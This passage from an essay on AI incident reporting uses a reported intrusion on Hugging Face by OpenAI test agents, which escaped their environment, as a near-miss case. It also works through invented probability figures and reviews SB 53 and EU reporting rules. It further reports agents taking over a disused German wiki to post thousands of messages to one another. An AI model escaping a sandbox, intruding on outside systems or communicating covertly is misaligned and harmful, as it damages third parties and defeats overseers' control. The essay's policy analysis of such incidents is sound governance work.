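| OECD: AI incident | Probably | Yes, if ChatGPT contributed |
| OECD: AI hazard | Yes, for much greater harm | Possibly, if ChatGPT did not contribute |
| Existential catastrophe | No | No |

### What a near miss is worth

Safety engineers use "near miss" for an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The intrusion did some harm, but it was also a near miss for much greater harm. Under a definition based on realised harm, only the stolen data and the cost of repairs count, so the intrusion ranks far below a death. That ranking is right for a court awarding compensation, because the court can compensate Hugging Face only for harm it suffered.

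Someone who defines risk as probability times severity also has to ask what the event reveals about the next one. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a developer's test environment is sound. If it is, agents have a 1 in 100 chance of escaping in a given year, and if it isn't, they have a 1 in 2 chance. Suppose also that 1 escape in 100 destroys $100 billion of property. Then one escape occurs and costs its victim $1 million:

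| | Before the escape | After the escape |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the environment is unsound | 10% | 85% |
| Chance of an escape in the next year | 5.9% | 42.5% |
| Expected loss in the next year | $59 million | $425 million |

With these invented figures, a record of realised harm would show $1 million, but the expected loss rises by $366 million a year if nobody repairs the environment. An event that causes little harm can be very informative if people had thought it unlikely.

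A near miss can also be reassuring in one respect. Suppose analysts thought the chance that an escape ends in disaster was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 2. After one escape without a disaster, the probability that the 1 in 2 rate is correct falls from 50% to 34%. Near misses are therefore evidence that escapes happen and, more weakly, that they usually end without catastrophe.

The test conditions limit what anyone can infer from the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, and the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the intrusion. Agents doing ordinary work with full safeguards might be much less likely to escape. But developers will keep running difficult tests on their most capable models, so the case is directly relevant to the danger from testing.

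The fourth kind of critical safety incident in California's definition is the only one that treats an event as evidence about probability. To decide whether an event demonstrates "materially increased" risk, an official needs some idea of what the risk was before. SB 53 doesn't require companies to estimate that earlier risk, let alone publish it. In the invented example, the expected loss rises about sevenfold, which most people would call material, but an official who had never seen the starting figure of $59 million couldn't know how much it had risen.

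Arnold and Llerena would avoid the problem by requiring reports of events that are likely to change what governments know, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, whether or not anyone is harmed. This would produce more reports, so they suggest periodic reporting for less urgent events. Küsters compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. These arguments are strong for systems like the one at OpenAI, whose most dangerous tests take place before release, when the EU's exemption is most likely to apply.

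A reporting rule can only cover near misses that somebody notices. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet as early as May. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to communicate with one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report, although nobody had shown measurable harm (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

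Because detection is so patchy, the number of known near misses doesn't reliably show how often they happen. The day after OpenAI's first disclosure, someone interviewed by Fortune (2026) said there were now "enough data points" to show a trend towards models that could plausibly cause serious harm. The trend in what models can do is well supported, but the count of incidents could also rise because companies are looking harder. If a company checked a tenth of its logs one year and found two escapes, then checked all its logs the next year and found ten, its best estimate of the true number would have fallen from 20 to 10.
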